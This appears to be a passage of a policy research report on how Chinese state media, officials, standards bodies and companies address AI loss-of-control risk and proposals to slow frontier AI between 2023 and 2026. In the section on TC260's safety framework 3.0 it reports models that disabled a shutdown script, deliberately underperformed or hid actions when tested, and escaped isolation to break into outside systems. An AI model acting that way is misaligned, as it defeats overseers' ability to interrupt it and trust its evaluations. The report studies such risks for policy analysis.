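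Qing's recommendations were much less dramatic. Qing said governments should draw red lines, keep AI under human control at all times, and leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Since a broad agreement was unlikely soon, Qing suggested that they build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be realistic diplomacy, but it would delay talks on the danger that Qing found most alarming.

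In the article, Qing complained that negotiations on a single global standard often take years while the technology changes constantly, so governments respond only after a risk has spread. Qing proposed speeding up governance, partly by using AI to detect risks and trace security flaws, though the same complaint could also support a good argument for slowing the technology.

Qing's concern with inequality may help explain this choice. The article cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital, and it criticises unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. Someone who thinks poorer countries have a right to catch up is unlikely to want a halt that would keep them behind, although Qing did not discuss one.

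### How much the *Qiushi* article means

Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, considers the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The blogger jacquesthibs, who reported Sheehan's view in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), added that others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. He also noted that the article does not call for slowing down.

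The earlier texts support Sheehan's judgement. China Daily had mentioned risks to human survival in 2023, but it is a much less important paper and is written for foreigners. Zhong attributed the gravest fears to Hinton and Musk, and wrote for *Qiushi*'s website rather than the magazine. Qing stated the danger directly, in Chinese, in a journal that Party officials read for guidance.

On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website reprinted the first part of the article, which describes the challenges, with the warning unchanged, so the sentence was not a slip. The reprint leaves out the recommendations but links to the full text. It credits Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, who edited Zhong's commentary in July, so a small number of editors may partly explain the website's coverage of loss of control.

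There are also good reasons not to read the article as policy. It gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, which may be a pen name of the kind Party publications often use. Qing quoted Xi's July speech at length and called it fundamental guidance, but did not attribute the sentence about human survival to Xi or to any Party document. No ministry has to act on the article. *Qiushi* comes out twice a month on a fixed schedule, so the issue's appearance three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen is not in itself a signal.

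Sheehan's claim and the cautious reading can both be right, because the first is about the language and the second is about policy. The article makes it safer for Chinese experts and officials to discuss human extinction in public, since they can now cite *Qiushi*, but it does not oblige them to act on the risk.

There is a smaller disagreement about how to translate *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发). According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. In English, an intelligence explosion means a runaway process in which AI improves itself ever faster, while a burst could be any period of rapid progress. The stricter meaning fits the rest of the article better, because Qing described AI as able to iterate by itself and wrote that advanced agents already showed signs of continuous self-evolution. The article's words about human survival do not depend on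 how the term is translated.

### From 2023 to 2026

| Date | Outlet and author | On the danger | On slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | China Daily, unsigned | AI could become uncontrollable | Wants a pause |
| 9 January 2026 | *People's Daily*, Peng Fei and Zeng Yi | Superintelligence could be catastrophic | Zeng would slow down "a bit" |
| 11 June 2026 | *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei | AI is a tool | Wants China to seize the opportunity |
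| 19 July 2026 | *Qiushi* website, staff commentator | Bias and misuse of data | Rejects stability without speed |
| 24 July 2026 | *Qiushi* website, Zhong Yan | Loss of control is a real risk | Rejects refusing to develop AI |
| September 2026 | *Global Times* | Relays American warnings | Attacks Amodei's plan |
| 16 November 2026 | *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan | AI could threaten human survival | Proposes red lines, no slowdown |

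Between 2023 and 2026, the warnings became more authoritative and sympathy for a pause faded, but no single outlet clearly changed its position. The 2023 comment and the 2026 articles come from different publications with different readers, and these seven entries are prominent texts, not a sample of all state media coverage. China Daily's headline about going slow, published nearly three years after its "suspension button" piece, suggests that its editors still found the idea acceptable for foreigners.

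A pause would also now hurt China more, because its companies had become close rivals of the American labs and the best-known plan to slow down came with export controls. Editors who had risked nothing by supporting a pause earlier now had reasons to be wary, whatever they thought of the danger.

Writers still have considerable freedom to disagree about that danger. On 13 November, three days before *Qiushi* printed its warning, the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily* published an essay by the Marxist scholar Zhang Min (张敏, 2026) in a column for academic debate. Zhang argued that AI's autonomy is limited and derives from people, because organisations set its goals, its training data reflect human history, and its progress depends on what society can produce. If the leadership had settled on an official view of whether AI can acquire goals of its own, it would probably not have let two central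 publications differ so openly in the same week.

The coverage varied much less on speed. After Xi's speech in July, the pieces on *Qiushi*'s website and in the magazine all combined continued development with stronger safeguards, and two repeated his image of the horse. This agreement is good evidence of the line editors believed they should follow, but not of what the writers privately thought, and it cannot show whether a ministry was quietly considering limits on training. The clearest sign that *Qiushi*'s warning had begun to influence policy would be similar wording in a Party plan or a leader's speech, which ministries would have to act on.

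## What Chinese officials said about stopping or slowing AI

In the main public record from 2023 to 2026, no Chinese leader, minister or spokesperson endorsed stopping or slowing frontier AI. Officials often warned that people could lose control of AI, and asked for safeguards and worldwide rules. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the foreign ministry complained of "threat narratives", then gave a much milder answer a day later. On 8 December 2026 a reporter asked the ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown, and its spokesperson, Mao Ning, answered neither yes nor no.

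These statements commit China to different things. Warning about a danger doesn't commit it to any action. Calling for people to be able to stop an AI system means accepting a requirement for every system, but development can continue. Calling for global rules means accepting some outside limit in principle, though its strictness is unknown until governments write the rules. Only an agreement to slow down would require Chinese developers to build stronger models later than they otherwise could.

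### From Zhang Jun's stop button to Xi's speech

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke about being able to stop AI at a Security Council briefing on 18 July 2023, less than four months after the pause letter. According to the excerpts that MIRI collected, he wanted regulation to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He asked the international community to set up ways to warn of risks and respond to them, and to test AI throughout its life cycle so that mankind could "press the stop button at critical moments".

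The stop button Zhang wanted would let people halt AI in an emergency, whereas the signatories of the pause letter wanted developers to stop before there was one. The button could in principle end a training run too, since training is part of a system's life cycle. But in the passage MIRI quotes, Zhang did not explain who would press it or what would count as a critical moment.

China backed two documents on AI governance in autumn 2023, neither of which asked developers to pause. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative, issued in October, supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. It also called for using AI to prevent AI's risks, which would require developing the technology further. In November, China signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States and other countries at the British government's AI Safety Summit. The signatories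 agreed that AI should be developed safely and that countries could best deal with many of its risks by cooperating.

A year later, in November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This red line is clearer than most that the scientists proposed in Beijing. It restricts a single use of AI, so a company can respect it without changing the models it trains.

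Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closest to the reasoning behind the slowdown calls. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, he warned that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in 2026, also blamed competition. But Ding proposed that all countries discuss robust rules under the UN, so that AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a Pandora's box.

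At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global AI governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". He expressed urgency only about governance, not about stopping or slowing AI.

Xi's speech at the same conference on 17 July 2026 has the most authority of these statements, because ministries take their line from him. He said that with AI advancing at "a staggering speed", it was necessary to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for a global framework based on consensus.

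Xi treated the speed of AI's development as a reason for stronger safeguards, whereas an advocate of slowing down would have used it to argue for a slower pace. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, while Zhang had compared it to a wild horse that might bolt. Both men wanted firm control over AI, and neither suggested stopping it.

### Silence on the appeals of 2023 and 2025

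Chinese officials do not mention the pause letter or the superintelligence statement in MIRI's excerpts or in the ministry's 2026 replies. These are only their best-known statements, so officials may have commented on other occasions.

Even complete silence from Chinese officials would be weak evidence of what the government thought. Foreign ministry spokespeople mostly comment on news when a reporter asks, and in 2026 reporters from Reuters and Bloomberg did. The slowdown calls also concerned China much more directly than the earlier appeals, since Amodei's essay discussed what Washington should do about Chinese AI.

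### The foreign ministry's two replies in September

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, gave the first reply at a regular briefing on 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay. In Xinhua's English version, he said that "fear-mongering", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and served no one's interest.

The Chinese text can be read differently. Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), an article by a Shanghai news site on China's second response about AI risk, includes both the question and the answer. A Reuters reporter had asked about the executives' call for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Guo first said that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI. He then criticised "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事), which could refer to narratives about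 the threat from AI or from China.

The second meaning fits at least as well, because the question had described China as a danger. Xinhua chose "fear-mongering", which favours the first, and left out the part of the question about national security. A foreign reader would therefore conclude that Beijing had dismissed the fear of AI itself, although Xi had expressed that fear two months earlier. Guo's answer in Chinese contains no opinion on whether AI development should slow down.

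President Trump had meanwhile said that there was a sick conspiracy against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it, according to Guancha. Guo's reply does not seem to support that claim about China.

After the next day's briefing, a Bloomberg reporter asked the ministry to explain its view further and to say how China judged the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. Because the question came after the briefing and the ministry published the reply on its website, Guo's colleagues probably drafted it with some care. Guo said only that China had noted the remarks by people in the American AI industry, and did not mention threat narratives, confrontation or vicious competition again.

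Guo instead warned that the faster AI advances, the more important it is to keep it directed towards good, to calibrate regulation precisely and to improve the measures against loss of control in good time. Xi had said nearly the same thing in July. MIRI's excerpt from his speech, which omits some words from the middle, also begins with AI's speed and ends with measures against loss of control. Guo was therefore probably repeating Xi's formula, which is the safest thing a spokesperson can do, rather than making a concession to Amodei.

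The rest of the reply, which Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) summarises in English, is mostly about China's good record. Guo said China gave equal weight to development and security, and mentioned the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities had published the day before. He made a general promise to prevent misuse but did not discuss biological weapons.

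His one point that bears on the American plan was that individual countries or companies could hardly find effective solutions by themselves, and that the UN should be the main channel. This counts against Amodei's plan, which leaves authoritarian states until last, but not against a slowdown that every country joined. The standard also suits China, because an agreement among all countries could take many years, and Chinese developers would face no new international limit in the meantime.

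The first reply shaped the foreign coverage. Rao (2026) wrote on 14 September, in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, that Beijing had dismissed the American calls. That fairly described Guo's tone that day, but the milder reply came a day later, and neither reply contains a refusal. The commerce ministry showed the clearest official hostility when it objected to Amodei's essay.

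### Mao Ning's answer in December

The question on 8 December was more specific. Zhang Han (张晗, 2026) gives the exchange in full in *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* (Does China agree to a coordinated slowdown in AI development?), a report for the *Global Times* website. The reporter said that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, the AI industry should not halt development unilaterally without a global agreement to slow down that included China. The reporter then asked for China's comment and whether it agreed to slow AI development in coordination with others.

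Mao said that China had noted the remarks. She repeated Guo's three points: AI should develop in a direction that benefits people, regulation should be precisely calibrated, and measures against loss of control should be improved in good time. She added that China supported in-depth exchanges and practical cooperation on AI safety at the UN and other multilateral platforms that would lead to a global framework with broad consensus.

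Her wording differs from Guo's in three ways:

- She left out the words "the faster AI advances". Guo had used speed as a reason for more safeguards, but Mao did not mention it, although the question was about speed.
- She dropped Guo's remark that individual countries and companies could not solve the problem by themselves.
- She specifically supported talks on AI safety, where Guo had spoken of AI governance in general.

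The first two changes may mean little, because Mao's answer is only two short paragraphs long. The third is slightly closer to what supporters of an agreement want, since talks on AI safety would be a natural place to discuss a slowdown if another government proposed one.

Mao's answer fits a government that has not decided whether to support a slowdown, since a spokesperson cannot announce a policy that the leadership has not approved. It fits equally well a government that has decided against a slowdown and would rather not be blamed for it. If the ministry had wanted to reject the idea openly, Mao could have said that China opposed it or repeated the complaint about threat narratives. The government also had an easy opportunity to support a slowdown, because Amodei had just made China's participation a condition.

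### Chen Yixin's list of dangers

Officials who call AI dangerous often mean different dangers than the signatories of the appeals do. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration of China. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI.

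Chen was most concerned that "hostile forces" might use AI to wage "public-opinion wars" and "cognitive warfare". They could use deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to invent political rumours and divide society. Chen wrote that such abuse could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". He also worried that foreign intelligence agencies would use AI to gather state data and trade secrets, and that AI was getting better at finding flaws in computer systems and writing software to exploit them. Rao counted six main risks in the essay.

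In Bloomberg's account, all of these dangers come from people using AI against China rather than from AI acting against everyone. Slower progress in American laboratories might reduce some of the dangers, but Chen did not mention the American calls, and Bloomberg found no sign that he had timed the essay to answer them.

Chen also warned that countries with a lead in AI might invoke national security to restrict technology, monopolise industry standards and build closed ecosystems. In this view, falling behind is a security risk. A pause that froze the current order would preserve an American lead, so Chen would probably not favour it.

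A state security minister would naturally write about spies and subversion, so the essay is weak evidence of how the rest of the leadership ranks the dangers. His ministry's view would still matter in any serious negotiation. A slowdown would need verification, which might mean letting foreigners inspect Chinese data centres. A ministry so concerned about foreign intelligence would probably resist that.

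### What Trump and Xi told their publics

The two presidents discussed AI in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so its announcements about SI are not about superintelligence in the sense of the October 2025 statement.

Before the talks in Washington on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject of AI guardrails "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese readout of the meeting does not confirm this. In it, Xi said that the two countries should each use their own strengths and not guard against each other. He also said they could continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse, while people kept control of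 the technology. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) described this as Xi bringing a US-China AI dialogue to Trump. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had just held their first such dialogue.

The meeting's one practical result was a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement, which also promised another exchange on SI by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. It could help them avoid misunderstandings after an accident, but it does not restrict AI research. On 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's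 *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

They met again for an hour on 19 November. The setting was friendly, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, noted that there was fresh friction over American restrictions on AI chips, which Washington had tightened three days earlier. The two governments then gave rather different accounts of what the presidents had said about AI:

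| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump: both sides favour at least "minimum guardrails" | Not mentioned |
| Military AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: people must be involved in military decisions | Not mentioned |
| AI in general | Trump: both sides have a strong interest in it | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
| Next steps | None given for the guardrails | Xi: more communication and coordination against safety risks |

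Trump described the guardrails in an interview with NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum". On the same day he said he opposed strong regulations meant to suppress the technology and would not allow them, so he evidently did not mean a slowdown.

Bessent gave his account a day later. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The difference matters because the second version could still allow a small drone to choose its own target. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained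 how the understanding would work.

Xinhua's official accounts mention neither understanding. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the English version, includes Xi's remark about human control but nothing about guardrails or weapons. The longer Chinese version adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, in that order. Xi may have agreed to more in private than Xinhua reported, or Trump and Bessent may have made a loose conversation sound like a deal. Either way, Beijing has not publicly committed to what they described.

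Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could harm innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. Xi's more cautious message is awkward for Americans who assume that China is the main obstacle to cooperation, but he did not ask Trump to slow AI development.

### Do the statements show willingness to coordinate?

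In a July 2026 memo, MIRI wrote that China had "consistently signaled a willingness to engage on global AI governance" since at least 2017, and that Chinese officials' statements demonstrated a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". Sorting the statements by content makes it easier to see how far they support MIRI's view.

| What the official did | Statements |
|---|---|
| Named a grave danger | Zhang Jun (2023), Ding (2025), Xi (July 2026), Chen (September 2026), Guo (15 September 2026), Mao (December 2026) |
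| Asked that people be able to stop or control AI | Zhang Jun (2023), Xi (July, September and November 2026), Guo (15 September 2026), Mao (December 2026) |
| Asked for global rules or institutions | Global AI Governance Initiative (2023), Ding and Li (2025), Xi (July 2026), Guo (15 September 2026), Mao (December 2026) |
| Agreed to slow down | Nobody |

MIRI's first claim, about willingness to engage, is well supported. Chinese officials from spokesperson to president have asked for international rules, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The second claim is vaguer, because two governments can both want to coordinate on "the problem of AI" but have different problems in mind. MIRI is mainly concerned with superintelligence, while Chen was concerned with foreign propaganda and espionage.

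The memo also makes the government look somewhat more alarmed than it is. Seven of its 12 entries are official statements or agreements, none of which contains a proposal to slow AI. The other five concern scholars and CnAISDA. The only entry that mentions a pause records Zeng Yi's signature, and he does not speak for the government.

MIRI set out to collect promising signals, so it left out the less promising ones. Its excerpt from Xi's July speech includes his warning about loss of control but not his wish for AI to run fast. It also omits his objection to stretching the concept of national security, which Bloomberg mentions in its report on Chen's essay. The claim about 2017 comes from China's plan for developing a new generation of AI, whose best-known goal is for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. A government can seek both leadership and international rules, but someone deciding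 whether China would accept a halt needs to know about both.

The memo also does not consider how little the statements commit China to. China gets credit for proposing a global framework at the UN, but is unlikely to have to honour the offer while the American president opposes global regulation. The nuclear agreement of 2024 is the memo's best evidence against this objection because both presidents accepted a specific limit, but sensible military leaders would want that limit even without an agreement.

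Events after July partly support MIRI's view. China agreed to the channel for incidents, and Xi raised human control with Trump in person twice in two months. Over the same period, Trump publicly ruled out governing AI jointly with China. If talks fail, the reason may not be Chinese unwillingness to meet.

In their replies to the slowdown calls, Guo and Mao used almost the same words as Xi, so the three statements amount to one official line that the ministry repeated. The repetition is good evidence that the leadership approves of the line, but no evidence that separate parts of the government reached the same view independently.

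Based on these statements, Beijing would probably attend talks on AI safety and might discuss a slowdown there, but the statements do not show that it wants one. A conditional offer would be much better evidence, even a vague promise that Chinese companies would hold back if American ones did. Amodei has made restraint by American companies conditional on China's participation. Mao could have made the same offer in return on 8 December but did not.

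## Chinese rules, safety bodies and company conduct

No known Chinese rule requires a developer to stop training a more powerful model. The nearest equivalents are voluntary. Three Chinese companies have joined an international pledge that includes a conditional halt, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has published thresholds for suspending development. Loss of control is much better established as a concern in official documents. In 2024 the national AI safety framework mentioned it as a future possibility, and in 2026 the framework described models that had refused to shut down.

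### The safety framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260, which the Carnegie Endowment calls China's most influential AI standards body, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement on Xinhua's website (新华网), research institutes and companies helped TC260 draft the third version under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. One of the institutes belongs to the Cyberspace Administration.

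Besides runaway AI, the framework covers risks such as leaked data, biased algorithms and illegal content, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security.

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a newsletter annex from a European project that follows Chinese standards. In the framework, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024) singled out this scenario, in which AI tries to seize control from humans, from many more ordinary risks.

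Version 2.0, released in September 2025, described the scenario in more detail. The Straits Times reported that TC260 envisaged a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence, after which the system would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The committee also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

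TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now describes the leap as a process already under way. It opens with a warning that AI has begun to accelerate itself, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. It calls for vigilance about whether "the speed and direction" of the technology will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had given much the same reason for slowing down. The same year of rapid progress better explains the two warnings, because a bilingual document of some 130 pages takes months to prepare and so can't have been a reply to Amodei.

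The new version also deals with shutdown, in a box about unexpected autonomous behaviour. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes three things that individual models have done:

- After a user ordered a model to shut down, it altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task.
- Models that recognised a test deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
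- To raise their test scores, models exploited a flaw to break out of isolation and then broke into real systems outside.

The third example closely matches the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face in July, though TC260 names no company. The committee concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI and makes safety tests less trustworthy. In a later passage, it warns that an AI agent with a legitimate task could decide on its own to launch a cyberattack.

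Several of these behaviours would cross the red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024, but TC260 classifies them only as risks that developers must manage in proportion to their severity.

TC260's general principles lean towards development. The committee calls innovation in AI the "first priority" (第一要务) and proposes regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that leave developers room for mistakes. It compares good regulation to running alongside the technology. It promises timely measures against anything that endangers national security or human survival, which could include an order to stop. It also wants countries to work out common norms on catastrophic risks. But it also lists foreign export controls, an obstacle to China's AI development, as a safety risk because they could cut China off from chips and software.

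### What developers have to obey

Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark, which regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. It has more force than an ordinary recommendation because a Chinese company that departs from a text the regulator helped to write risks trouble over its next product.

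央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, describes how checks would work under the framework. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft it, said that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology centre, acknowledged in the report that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails. A rule that stopped training at a certain level of danger would depend on such testing.

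The binding rules are narrower. In July 2026 Xinhua said that the newly amended Cybersecurity Law had brought AI into the country's legal system for cybersecurity, and that keeping AI controllable did not mean putting it in shackles. The law's article on AI supports research, computing infrastructure and risk monitoring, but does not limit how capable a model may be.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI have more practical effect. Providers must assess their services before offering them to the public, and regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. But the assessments focus mainly on politically sensitive content, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China.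 A company could therefore train a far stronger model and use it privately to build the next one, the scenario that most worries people who fear recursive self-improvement.

Rules for AI agents address control more directly. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a danger in new guidelines. The Straits Times reported that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over its decisions. TC260 is planning more detailed standards. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight of them and mentions limits on autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system. These measures resemble the stop button that China's UN ambassador asked for in 2023, but they don't restrict training.

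### Company pledges

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments issued by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study the safety of frontier AI. They did not agree on a level of danger at which they would stop development. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that broke them would mainly risk its reputation and its standing with the ministry.

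At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Singer and colleagues report that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time and that 01.AI and MiniMax joined at the Paris summit in February 2025.

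These three companies have thus accepted a conditional halt in principle, although none of their executives is known to have signed a public appeal for one. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. Zhipu had not published a framework by the deadline, the Paris summit. Until a company states its threshold, outsiders cannot tell when it should stop, and its promise is too vague to count as a firm commitment to halt development.

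Singer and colleagues see the Chinese commitments as a sign that ideas from abroad can spread into China when they suit its interests. That seems right for testing and safety teams, which also help a company sell a reliable product. But the domestic version does not include the clause about not developing a model.

### Thresholds in Shanghai

The most precise Chinese text on when to stop is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should tolerate. Together they divide models into three zones:

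| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both |

In a technical report the same month, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory used the method to test recent models for seven dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems, and AI research beyond human control. All the models fell into the green or yellow zones, so the method would not have required halting any of them.

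The yellow line serves much the same purpose as the early-warning thresholds that Chinese and Western scientists had proposed in Venice ten months earlier. That proposal probably influenced it, because people from both organisations took part in the scientists' dialogues. American companies had also been using capability thresholds in their safety policies since 2023, so the dialogues were probably one source among several.

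The framework is voluntary. A developer that adopts it decides alone whether a model has entered the red zone, and no regulator has to confirm that decision or enforce the suspension. The framework is useful because a regulator that wanted a stopping rule could use the one it contains.

Later tests had more worrying results. Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks on 19 July 2026. The next month, it reported in a headline in its *AI Safety in China* that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. That threshold is not necessarily a red line as the 2025 framework defines it. Concordia AI can publish such findings but has no power to make developers respond.

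Science Net, a Chinese news site, reported that experts at the forum where the platform was launched also discussed how to manage agents that get out of control, and released risk-grading norms and emergency plans along with the monitoring tools. Emergency plans are written on the assumption that development will continue and something may go wrong.

### The Wuzhen report

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the cyberspace regulator, holds a summit each year in Wuzhen. In late 2025 its expert committee proposed a framework for frontier AI centred on the UN, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. At the 2026 summit, which opened on 3 November, it released the report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (前沿人工智能安全与治理2026).

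Its recommendations are known only from a Sina Finance article labelled as AI-generated, so the details may be wrong. According to the article, where the consequences would be widespread and hard to reverse, the authors wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance, and keep ways for people to take over a system, limit it, return it to an earlier version or shut it down.

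If that account is accurate, following the report's advice would delay the release of some models and make others easier to switch off, but developers could continue training in the meantime. The World Internet Conference cannot enforce its advice, though its links to the regulator make the report a fair guide to what officials find acceptable.

| Document | Issuer | Binding? | What would trigger a halt | Who would order it |
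|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Cyberspace regulator and other agencies | Yes | A public service that breaks the rules | Regulators |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Governments and companies at the summit | No | Risks the company can't keep below its own threshold | The company |
| Chinese safety commitments (2024) | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | No | Nothing stated | Nobody |
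| Shanghai framework (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | No | A model that crosses a red line | The developer |
| Safety framework 3.0 (2026) | TC260, guided by the regulator | No, but a benchmark | Possibly a threat to human survival | Not specified in its principles |
| Wuzhen report (2026) | World Internet Conference | No | Apparently a capability threshold, before deployment | Apparently the developer |

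The one binding text lets regulators stop a service, while the texts that mention stopping development leave the decision to the developer.

### How CnAISDA came about

Several of the scientists behind the appeals and dialogues helped build CnAISDA. Singer, Elmgren and Guest reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and some Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. At a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in response to remarks by Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the pause letter. The next month the Party's Central Committee adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". It did not explain which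 dangers it meant, but a later official commentary mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms.

Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the national institute. Zeng Yi had announced a Chinese AI Safety Network in June, and in September he showed a slide at the UN with a name almost identical to CnAISDA's current Chinese name. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, hosted by Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and an institute led by Xue Lan.

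CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. This structure spared the government from choosing among them. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, which uses a phone number and address at the university. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and a budget of £50 million a year.

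The Carnegie paper profiles four people as builders of the network. Two of them, Yao and Zeng, are known supporters of a pause or prohibition, though neither seems to have used the network to ask for a halt. The other two, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, have supported only red lines. The network's website does not mention Fu, but she announced its launch in a newspaper article.

In a document for the Paris launch, CnAISDA called for scientific consensus on risks and red lines, and for international action to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. The English text is slightly firmer because a threshold can commit a developer to act when a model reaches it.

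The name also puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

### CnAISDA's ties to the government

The Carnegie researchers accept the founders' claim of government support but could not establish which part of the government gave it. One candidate is the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, which has taken a larger role in AI.

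They think Beijing backed the network mainly to have a seat in international discussions, but that its leaders also appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. The government gives up little under this arrangement. CnAISDA does not test Chinese models on the state's behalf or impose requirements on developers. A similar institute in Britain can at least discover that a model is dangerous, while CnAISDA relies on what its members find in their own work.

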